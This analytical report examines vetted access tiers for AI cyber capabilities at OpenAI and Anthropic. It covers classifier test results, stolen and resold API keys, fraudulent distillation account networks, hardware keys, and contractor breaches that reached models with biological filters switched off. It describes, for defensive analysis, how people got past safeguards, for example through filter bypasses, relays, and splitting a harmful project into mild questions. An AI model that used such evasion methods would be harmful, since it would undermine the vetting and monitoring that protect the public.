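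In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule stops only attackers who state their intent. Anthropic backs some of these bans with filters. Help Net Security reports that the Red Team tier still blocks the deployment of ransomware in real time. The program also leaves the safeguards for other fields in place, so approval as a penetration tester doesn't give a user access to restricted biology capabilities.

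With a single tier, a malware analyst gets the same help with exploits as a penetration tester, even if she doesn't need it. More tiers let the developer withhold more of the capabilities each user doesn't need, but every tier needs its own admission criteria, tests and claim about users.

The account system also has to be able to separate users. Anthropic lets Enterprise customers assign access by role and advises them to give each team only the tier it needs. On the smaller Team plan, Defense Access applies to everyone, so if the forty-person company uses that plan, its accountant also gets the loosened safeguards.

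### Two proposals for deciding who gets what

*Asymmetry by Design* describes a defender-focused approach in which a developer first assesses how dangerous the model's capabilities are and sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in open-source software. The developer then rates potential users on their maturity (whether they can use the capability securely) and their criticality (how much other people depend on them).

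The paper offers three approaches. Under Promote Access, the developer makes low-risk capabilities widely available and may subsidize their use. Manage Access gives riskier capabilities to selected defenders, such as security firms and infrastructure operators, under closer control. Deny by Default limits the most dangerous capabilities to a very small group, in the extreme case only the developer and governments. Other organizations could still benefit, for example if the model's operator attacked their systems on request and reported the weaknesses.

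The two ratings can conflict. A water company may be critical but have poor security, so giving it a powerful model could create a new way for attackers to reach that model. The developer could instead give the company a tool with fewer capabilities, or arrange for a more mature security firm to do the work.

Wybitul proposes basing access on the content of the model's answer. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and attach a verification requirement to each. In his biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system would check the category of each answer as the model generates it. If the user lacks the required credential, the system would refuse and name the one she needs. If the category is unclear, it can instead answer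 and keep more detailed logs.

Wybitul considers three ways to match a model's capabilities to a user's access tier. The developer could train separate models, which would be robust because the public model would lack the restricted knowledge, but this might require dozens of models. It could use classifiers, which already exist, but a classifier less capable than the model may miss things. The third option, which Wybitul describes as entirely theoretical, is a single model with a separate module for each category of knowledge. The developer would remove the sensitive knowledge from a base model, then train a new model in which that knowledge sits only in the modules. When a module activated, the system would check the user's authorization. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge.

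His best argument concerns requests that models already refuse. If a developer adds a way to get them answered after verification, honest users lose nothing, because they can ignore it and accept the refusal. But safety is unharmed only if verification deters nearly all adversaries. He assumes this without showing it, and even then it would not support an absence claim. Requiring verification for questions that models now answer freely is harder to justify, because honest users lose time and privacy.

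Like Wybitul's proposal, *Asymmetry by Design* reports no trial. It doesn't establish that mature and critical organizations are less likely to misuse a capability. A large bank would score well on both ratings and could still employ someone who would misuse the capability. Wybitul has no evidence that software can sort answers into risk categories accurately enough. He also concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that legitimate researchers need, in which case any restriction that stops the attacker also obstructs those researchers.

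OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs are closer to *Asymmetry by Design* because they approve users first and then give them a bundle of capabilities. OpenAI's Cyber models look like Wybitul's separate models, except that the public model still has much of the dangerous knowledge and merely refuses to use it.

### How OpenAI arrived at Blue and Red

OpenAI's program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership arrangement for organizations. In April, OpenAI expanded it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers for people who could authenticate themselves as defenders. Users in the highest tiers got GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software without its source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

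OpenAI's stated principle was that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The first participants it named, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), were mostly large banks and technology companies, such as Goldman Sachs, Citi, Cisco and CrowdStrike. By May there were three levels: ordinary GPT‑5.5, the same model with looser safeguards, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. Blue and Red replaced the two upper levels in August.

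These tiers have changed since then. In August, individuals could apply for Red, but OpenAI now accepts only organizations, though some individuals have access as an exception. Blue still reduces refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and older models, but GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. GPT‑6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. A safety case that refers to "Blue users" therefore needs to give a date and name the models.

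An employee's access can also depend on her employer's approvals. With GPT‑6 Astra, someone enabled only for Blue gets reduced refusals if her company is approved for Red, so a reviewer who counted only the people enabled for Red would miss her.

### How Anthropic arrived at three tiers

Anthropic began by choosing the users itself. In April 2026, through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release publicly, to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Because Anthropic trusted these users, its classifiers could flag their exchanges but didn't block them, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the model's system card.

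Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of the partners in the project by June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic was selecting partners for what *Asymmetry by Design* calls criticality. Security teams outside the project could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, which loosened safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models.

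The uses open to the public without approval also changed, which matters because a vetted tier adds less when public models allow more. Fable 5, released in June, made Mythos-class capability widely available but blocked dual-use cyber work. Opus 5 then had the same safeguards except for work on flaws in source code, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

The three tiers that replaced both programs on October 6 all include the same models, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, so moving up a tier mainly removes blocks. When deciding eligibility, Anthropic considers not only an applicant's honesty but also whether a government could compel the organization to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

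Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2 to every tier. It has also opened applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. In October, it was not yet reviewing these applications.

The table shows both programs after these changes.

| Tier | Who may apply | Models | Safeguards removed | Seat limit | Data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | General models | Some refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and older models | None published | Separate from the tier; approval doesn't include zero data retention |
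| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | General models and GPT‑5.6 Cyber; GPT‑6 Cyber with separate approval | Some refusals on newer general models too; Cyber models refuse least | None published | As for Blue, with an extra safety-processing requirement for GPT‑6 Cyber under zero data retention |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Many blocks on defensive work, such as malware analysis | No default limit | Required, with some exemptions |
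| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Same as Defense Access | Also blocks on penetration testing and exploit development | 75 | Same as Defense Access |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | Same as Defense Access | Also blocks on authorized tests of critical infrastructure | 25 | Same as Defense Access |

All forty employees of the penetration-testing company would fit within the limit for Red Team Access, but the company would have to leave out at least fifteen for Specialized Access. Every account administrator uses a seat. If a customer of the Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for developers, exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until the customer is back within the limit.

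Seat limits reduce the number of people a safety case has to cover, but the total can still be large. If 100 organizations filled their Red Team seats, 7,500 people would have access, and an absence claim would have to hold for all of them.

The exemptions from data retention matter most in the upper tiers, where Anthropic has removed the most blocks. Organizations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the program internally under zero data retention.

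### What the classifiers still stop

Anthropic tested the effect of its tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with a benchmark that requires a model to plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that the benchmark's makers wanted to capture the complexity and uncertainty of real attacks, which tests of isolated tasks miss. They were particularly concerned about models that enable people with little skill. Anthropic ran ten challenges five times each under three sets of safeguards, and Help Net Security reports the results.

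| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the trial | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time without any safeguards, almost the same as the 68% it achieved with Red Team Access. The comparison probably didn't use 50 trials, since 67.6% of 50 isn't a whole number. ETV Bharat equates the result without safeguards with Specialized Access, but this is doubtful because Help Net Security describes Specialized Access as having the fewest blocks, rather than none.

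The sample is small. If the 50 trials were independent, the true success rate with Red Team Access could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 79%. Five attempts at the same challenge aren't independent, so the uncertainty is greater than that range suggests. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between four successes and 34.

With Defense Access, all four trials that escaped the classifiers succeeded. At a 68% success rate, that would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers miss short or easy operations. A breakdown by challenge would help, since four successes on one challenge would mean that Defense Access lets that operation through almost every time.

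A real user could also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of at least one success. The failed attempts would be recorded as blocked requests, though, so the developer could notice the user before he succeeded if it reviewed them. Neither news report mentions disguised requests, so the perfect score without approval shows only that the classifiers recognize these operations when the prompts are undisguised.

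Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can share advanced cyber skills safely with more defenders. The results support that conclusion for the public and largely for Defense Access. For Red Team Access, they show that the classifiers no longer restrict this capability, so someone who stole a tester's account could expect about the same success rate as the tester.

Safety at that tier therefore depends on vetting, account control and monitoring. The remaining real-time blocks may still stop ransomware, but they didn't stop any of the operations in this test. Anthropic could keep running its other classifiers without letting them block anything, as it apparently did in Glasswing, and use the flags to decide which sessions staff should examine. A safety case for Red Team Access would need evidence of how well that works, and the blocking rate for the public would be irrelevant.

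### Tiers that are too strict or too loose

A tier is too strict if it blocks the work it was meant to allow. OpenAI had this problem with GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which completed 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test. Security researchers complained of persistent refusals, and OpenAI trained GPT‑5.6‑Cyber partly in response.

A blocked user may get a weaker model without choosing it, since Axios reported that Fable 5 passes some high-risk cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8. A penetration tester with a deadline could also switch to an open-weight model on her own computer. She might then find fewer flaws for her client, and the developer could no longer see her work. This argument is plausible, but neither company has published figures on how many honest users have switched for this reason.

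Strict limits on a lower tier can also push customers into a higher one. If Defense Access kept blocking a company's malware analysts, the company might apply for Red Team Access, which would give the analysts exploit help they don't need. The lower tier would look safer, but more people would have access to dangerous capabilities.

Developers usually hear quickly when their restrictions are too strict. OpenAI asks approved users to contact support when it blocks a clearly defensive request. A developer could also draw a random sample of blocked requests from each tier and have security specialists judge how many were legitimate.

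A tier that is too loose is harder to notice because a malicious user who gets what he wants has no reason to complain. One sign is that a large share of approved users never use the capabilities their tier unlocks, which suggests that a lower tier would be enough for them. Requests that don't fit the work described in the application are a more serious sign, as are bans concentrated in one tier. The developer could also have testers with Defense Access attempt operations reserved for Red Team Access, which would reveal gaps like those behind the four successes in Anthropic's test before an attacker found them.

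A developer that adjusts its tiers mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them over time. When OpenAI introduced GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, it published the rise in completed requests but no figure for misuse by people who already had the earlier model. Its later decision to keep standard safeguards on its newest general models for Blue users was an exception to this trend. A developer could guard against the trend by deciding in advance what evidence it needs before loosening a tier, such as a review of a few hundred randomly chosen sessions from existing users.

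## Keeping access with the person who was approved

A reviewer who approves a penetration tester has checked a person on a particular day. When a request to the model arrives a month later, the developer's system checks only a credential, such as a passkey or an API key (a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the account). If the credential is valid, the system treats the request as the tester's, whoever sent it.

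This can go wrong in four ways. A thief may have stolen the tester's credential without her noticing. She may have lent it to a colleague, or sold the whole account. Or someone may have opened the account in the name of a person who doesn't exist, often along with thousands of others. An outsider who comes in through a contractor's own log-in is a separate problem, since nobody has to steal or lend anything.

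A victim of theft pays for the thief's requests and will usually help the developer stop them, but a user who has sold her account will try to hide the sale.

### Stolen credentials

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over abuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which its cloud customers use OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the group, which it calls Storm-2139. Members gathered customers' credentials that were exposed in public sources. Some members wrote tools for abusing the service, and others sold access, often at several price levels. The buyers made forbidden images, often sexual images of celebrities.

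Azure OpenAI already had a form of vetting. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes it as a "Limited Access" service with eligibility criteria, and says that only approved customers could fully control the content filters. The thieves didn't have to meet those criteria because they used the keys of customers who already had. Microsoft alleges that they also used technical means to get around the filters and made thousands of harmful images. All of these are claims by a plaintiff and not findings by a court.

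Microsoft doesn't say how many keys the group stole. One tip sent to its lawyers described a proxy (a server that passes on other people's requests) with more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft doesn't confirm the number. The amended complaint of February 2025 named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A court order had already let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and members began to blame one another. The lawsuit seems to have disrupted the group, but only after the images had been made.

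Other criminals have continued to steal AI keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys left in the code. In other break-ins, affiliates took a company's AI keys from its software vendors, then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Better security at the company might not have prevented that theft, because the thieves got the keys from its vendors.

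The clearest sign that a key has been stolen is a sudden change in the account's activity, such as a new location, a much larger bill or an unfamiliar kind of work. A penetration-testing account is harder to judge because its owner also attacks a different company every few weeks. The developer can cancel a key as soon as it suspects theft, and can search public code for exposed keys before thieves find them.

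### Accounts that users lend or sell

Lending an account is probably the most innocent of the four failures and the hardest to measure. At the forty-person testing company, an employee without access might borrow a colleague's login to meet a deadline. The developer could look for overlapping sessions, or for more devices or longer working days than one person would have. None of these signs is reliable when both people work in the same office. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an estimate of how many vetted users lend their accounts.

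The simplest countermeasure is to make proper access easier to get than a borrowed log-in. Anthropic lets an approved organization add people without a new application, although in the two upper tiers they must belong to the team named in the original application. Seat limits work against this, because a company with 30 specialists and 25 seats has a reason to share log-ins.

The sale of ordinary accounts is much better documented, particularly in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes accounts for sale on the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram. It also describes "transfer stations", which buy API access abroad and resell it to users in China.

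ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, found access to Claude on sale for as little as 10% of the official price. Willison (2026), summarizing an investigation by Matt Lenhard, attributes such discounts to abused free trials, unprotected customer-service chatbots and stolen credit cards. Schmalbach also mentions subscription pooling. If buyers really are getting Claude, the controls on ordinary accounts haven't made illicit access expensive, since these buyers pay less than the official price.

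Resellers often don't supply the model they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. Individuals who didn't disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of these businesses. The researchers tested 24 endpoints (addresses where customers send requests for a particular model) at three of the 17 resellers. Answers from 11 endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares them with the advertised model's known response patterns. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official API but about 37% through the resellers.

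*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, through 20 relays, which are services that forward requests to a developer. It compared each relay's answers to factual questions with official answers collected at about the same time. Answers were noticeably different at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A different answer also doesn't prove that the relay swapped the model, because it may have changed the instructions or settings.

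A developer that counts advertisements for its model will therefore overestimate how many outsiders have it. It would learn more by buying access from the sellers and testing what it gets. This is cheap, since Wu and colleagues included only relays that accepted a first deposit of $15 or less. Both studies covered models that the public could already buy, so neither shows how often people sell accounts in Daybreak or Anthropic's Red Team tier.

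Resale is hard for the developer to see because a reseller can send many customers' requests through one credential. Hundreds of customers may then look like one busy customer. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined five open-source programs for running relays and found that none gave each customer a separate credential with the developer by default.

Anthropic found one such account while investigating a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Someone had created the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. More than a dozen unrelated customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through it within days, and the operator had logged in through proxies that a banned network of accounts also used. One customer had drafted the entire application in about an hour. Checking the account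 holder's passport would have identified the reseller but not the scientist who drafted the application.

Anthropic can now demand an identity check when it sees signs of resale, and it bans accounts that fail. This should work well against a buyer who has lost touch with the seller, but less well against a vetted user who rents out her account and can take another selfie whenever the developer asks.

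Resale also leads to more theft. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues' study of 428 routers, services that choose where to forward a request. Seventeen of them accessed the researchers' cloud credentials. A user who buys cheap model access from an unofficial reseller may therefore lose control of other accounts too.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

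The largest known networks were used for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers do this legitimately with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report added further campaigns. The figures below are all Anthropic's.

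| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
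| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

Anthropic says it attributed the three February campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, the timing also fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the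 new model within 24 hours.

The attributions are plausible, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it has without publishing the evidence. It also uses the February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported. ChinaTalk objects that Anthropic misread the trade, because ordinary Chinese developers are a much larger market than the handful of laboratories. Anthropic's own account partly supports this, since it describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Whoever sent the requests, Anthropic couldn't correctly name the holders of thousands of accounts.

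A limit on each account's activity would have caught some of these networks and missed others. At its peak, Alibaba's operation averaged about 860 exchanges per account per day, which is a lot for one person. Moonshot's ten-day operation spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is similar to a casual user's activity.

The developer therefore has to look for connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had identical patterns and coordinated timing. Prompts can also reveal a network when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of close variations on a data analysis request that would be unremarkable on its own. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization so it can ban them together.

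Even banning a large group of accounts may not keep its users out for long. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In another case, Anthropic removed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The example safety case assumes that banned novices struggle to return. That may hold for a novice working alone, but one who can buy access from an established reseller benefits from the reseller's experience.

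The evidence on vetted tiers is mixed. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not open to the public. This suggests that mass registration doesn't easily get past an approval process, although Anthropic could report only the attempts it had noticed. In February, however, it had listed security research programs, along with educational and startup accounts, among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Easier access for researchers can also attract impostors. Anthropic has since strengthened verification for all three routes.

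### Which defense stops which failure

Most account security measures were designed to stop thieves, and they do much less to stop a user who cooperates with an outsider. The table compares the main measures that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their vetted cybersecurity users.

| Defense | Stolen credentials | Lent accounts | Sold accounts | False identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-backed passkey | Stops password theft and most phishing, but not a hijacked session or a stolen API key | Weak, since the user can lend the key | Weak, since the seller can hand over the key | Adds the cost of a device |
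| API key that expires within seven days | Limits the thief to a week | Little effect | Makes the seller supply a new key every week | No effect |
| Short-lived workload identity | Leaves no permanent key to steal, but doesn't stop an intruder on the customer's server | Leaves no permanent key to lend | Doesn't stop a relay on the customer's server | No effect |
| Address allowlist | Stops use from other networks | Stops borrowers outside the network | Stops direct use by an outside buyer, but not a relay inside the network | Little effect |
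| Named seats | No effect | Gives colleagues a proper alternative | Little effect | Limits the number of users per approved organization |

The last column is the weakest. A developer's defense against false identities depends mainly on the strength of its document checks and its ability to link accounts to one another.

### Hardware keys and attestation

A passkey replaces the password with two mathematically linked keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays with the user. At each log-in, the website sends a random challenge, the user's device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Passkeys defeat ordinary phishing because the browser ties each one to the website's real address, so a lookalike site can't obtain a signature that works on the genuine one.

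Many passkeys are stored in a phone or password manager, which may copy them between devices. For individual members of its cybersecurity program, OpenAI also requires a physical security key whose private key can't leave the device. It confirms this through attestation. When the tester registers her security key, the device creates a new passkey and signs a statement about it with a second key that the manufacturer built in. OpenAI checks the signature to find out which model made the passkey and whether that model meets its requirements. It currently rejects two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

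Attestation is evidence about the device, not the person holding it. If the tester gives her security key and its PIN to a friend, the friend's log-in looks the same as hers. A physical key makes sharing less convenient, because only one person can hold it at a time, but she could log the friend in once and leave the session open.

OpenAI's rule also doesn't require members to use a physical key every time they log in. They need two secure sign-in methods, only one of which must be a physical key, and they can keep other passkeys for signing in. A safety case could therefore claim that every member's account has a physical key registered, but it would need log-in records to claim that the user logged in with one.

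An attacker can also get in after the tester has logged in. When she signs in, the website gives her browser a session token so that she doesn't have to sign in again for every request. Anyone who copies the token can take over the session without the hardware key. According to Anthropic, an affiliate of ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of such tokens from over 40 companies' Microsoft accounts in about 34 hours. Those weren't accounts with an AI developer, but any website that relies on session tokens has the same weakness. Developers can shorten sessions, tie tokens to one device, or ask for the hardware key again before a sensitive request.

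Some phishing uses the genuine website. In the same report, Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group that abused a sign-in method meant for linking a second device. The victim logs in at the real site and unknowingly approves the attacker's device. A passkey doesn't prevent this because the site's address is correct. The developer could switch off device-linking sign-in for vetted users.

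Account recovery can undo these protections if a thief can get in by claiming to have lost the key. OpenAI's support staff can't reset the log-in or remove the protection, so a locked-out user needs another registered method or a saved recovery key. Using a recovery key requires a 48-hour wait, which gives the real owner time to react if a thief has found it. But an honest user who loses all her log-in methods and recovery keys may never get her account back.

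OpenAI allowed individual members more time to comply than it first announced. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline as September 1, 2026, while OpenAI's help page now gives October 1. A claim that all individual members had hardware keys would therefore have to start no earlier than October.

The rule also leaves out the most capable tier almost entirely. Organizations go through a separate onboarding process, and the account setting that the rule depends on isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts. Because OpenAI now accepts only organizations for Daybreak Red, the published rule mostly covers individuals in the lower tier. OpenAI may impose equally strict rules on organizations, but its help page doesn't list them. A reviewer would have to ask how the forty-person company's employees log in.

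### Credentials for software

Hardware keys protect people who log in, but many requests to these models come from programs, which can't touch a security key and use API keys instead. A hardware key would not have prevented the Storm-2139 thefts, because anyone who found one of those API keys could use it from anywhere until somebody cancelled it.

Anthropic's first remedy is to allow only API keys that expire within seven days in Defense Access, its lowest vetted tier. If thefts happen at random moments in a key's life, a thief gets an average of three and a half days of use from a seven-day key. That is much better than the three weeks in the ShinyHunters case, as long as the thief can't steal the next key too. But these attacks can take much less than a week. In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

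From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will not allow API keys, and Anthropic already requires customers to turn them off for the two higher tiers. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation instead. The customer's cloud platform issues a signed statement of which program is running, the developer checks the signature against rules that the customer set up earlier, and the program gets a temporary credential. Because there is no permanent key for a programmer to leave in an app or on a public website, this would block the method that Storm-2139 used.

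An intruder who controls the customer's server can still request temporary credentials just as the program does, and so can a dishonest customer who runs a relay there. In both cases, the developer would see a correctly identified program at an approved company.

An address allowlist, which OpenAI requires for GPT‑6 Cyber, accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. A stolen credential therefore doesn't work from any other address. The protection is weaker if a registered address belongs to a shared service, such as a commercial VPN, because strangers may be able to send requests from it too.

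Reviewers can place more trust in some of these controls than in others. Anthropic's console keeps a vetted workspace inactive until its API key settings meet the rules, so the company can verify that condition for every customer. But for Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts an organization's own statement that its staff use company-controlled devices and that it limits outgoing network connections and has done background checks. If the statement is wrong, Anthropic may not find out until someone misuses the account.

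## When somebody else does the vetting

Developers leave some sign-ups, as well as background checks, to other companies. Many people reach a model through such an intermediary, and the developer may never learn their names. The developer can call these people vetted only if it knows how the intermediary chose them, or if it checks them itself.

### What the developer can see

Suppose the forty-person testing company uses a model through a cloud platform. The platform has the company's contract, payment details and log-in records. The model's developer may see little more than an account number and the volume of requests, unless it has arranged to see more. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, for instance, members of Anthropic's vetted cybersecurity program must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Without such an arrangement, the developer has to trust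 the platform to know its customer and notice suspicious use.

The company then builds a scanning tool on the model and sells it to 200 hospitals. The developer receives all their requests from one customer, which it may have vetted thoroughly. It can examine the requests if it keeps records, but it can't tell whether a request came from a hospital's security team or from a thief with a hospital log-in. Only the testing company or the hospital could find out. The testing company earns money from every user it admits, so it has less reason than the developer to turn people away.

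Contractors supply workers to the developer, for example to rate a model's answers or try to provoke harmful ones. The developer can record everything these workers type on its systems. But the contractor recruits and screens them, so the developer has to take the contractor's word for who they are.

Outside testers can have more dangerous access than ordinary customers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious evaluator could get help with a cyberattack from a "helpful-only" model, a version that doesn't refuse requests. It still argues for giving evaluators more access, because those who see too little of a model may miss a dangerous capability. A developer that switched every safeguard back on for outside testers would lose some of the evidence it needs for its safety case.

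### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced that only selected organizations would have it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) based this account on one unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that member's access with information that hackers had stolen from another company in the AI industry.

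Anthropic confirmed much less, saying that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. At that stage, Anthropic hadn't confirmed when the access began, how many people had it or what they did with it.

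Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the breach may also have exposed other Anthropic models, though this is unconfirmed. The group reportedly gave Mythos only simple tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. If that is true, a filter for harmful requests would have had nothing to flag, and Anthropic could have caught the group only by noticing that unauthorized people were using the model.

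David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. His warning is reasonable in general, but in Bloomberg's account the outsiders came in through a vendor, so stricter vetting of Amazon or Microsoft would not have stopped them. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. That is a guess, because the outsiders' success shows that there was a way in, but not that anyone else had used it.

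Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes what may be the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), several people working for data-labelling companies exploited a security flaw to get an API key, then used models outside their assignments. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, with no classifiers blocking biological requests. Anthropic says nobody took the model's weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

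The month, the model and the involvement of contractors all match Bloomberg's account. Bloomberg's report that the group still had access fits less well, because Anthropic was already investigating by then and says it contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Bloomberg's information may have been slightly out of date. The Next Web doesn't connect the two accounts, so it is uncertain whether they describe the same people.

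Anthropic's ninety-minute response was fast, but it could begin only after an outsider alerted the company. A promise in a safety case to remove intruders within a week would have been wrong here, because detection alone took longer.

### Eleven months without biological filters

The *Risk Report* also disclosed a much larger gap. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where people rate and test the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

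Outside vendors had vetted these workers. Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) describes these as low-level malicious actors. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red teamer.

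Weak screening might have mattered less if the filters had worked, but Anthropic itself had disabled them. A setting intended only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. No reviewer received the flags, and the only way to find a suspicious conversation later was to search the raw transcripts.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the human users had typed during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The Next Web and Clubic give the same figures for the results.

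| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other users | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

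The review is good evidence that open misuse was rare, because it covered all the affected traffic. It is weaker evidence about a careful infiltrator. Anthropic itself says such a person could have taken a job as a red teamer, and their harmful requests would then have looked like part of the work. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 35 of the 378 had involved misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty.

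The conversations were short, but that is only partly reassuring. Wybitul's attacker splits a harmful project into many mild questions, and a worker with thousands of exchanges could have spread such questions over many short conversations. To look for this, Anthropic would have to group the transcripts by worker and read each worker's questions together. The review's reliability also depends on how much harmful content Sonnet 5 missed, and neither news report gives an error rate.

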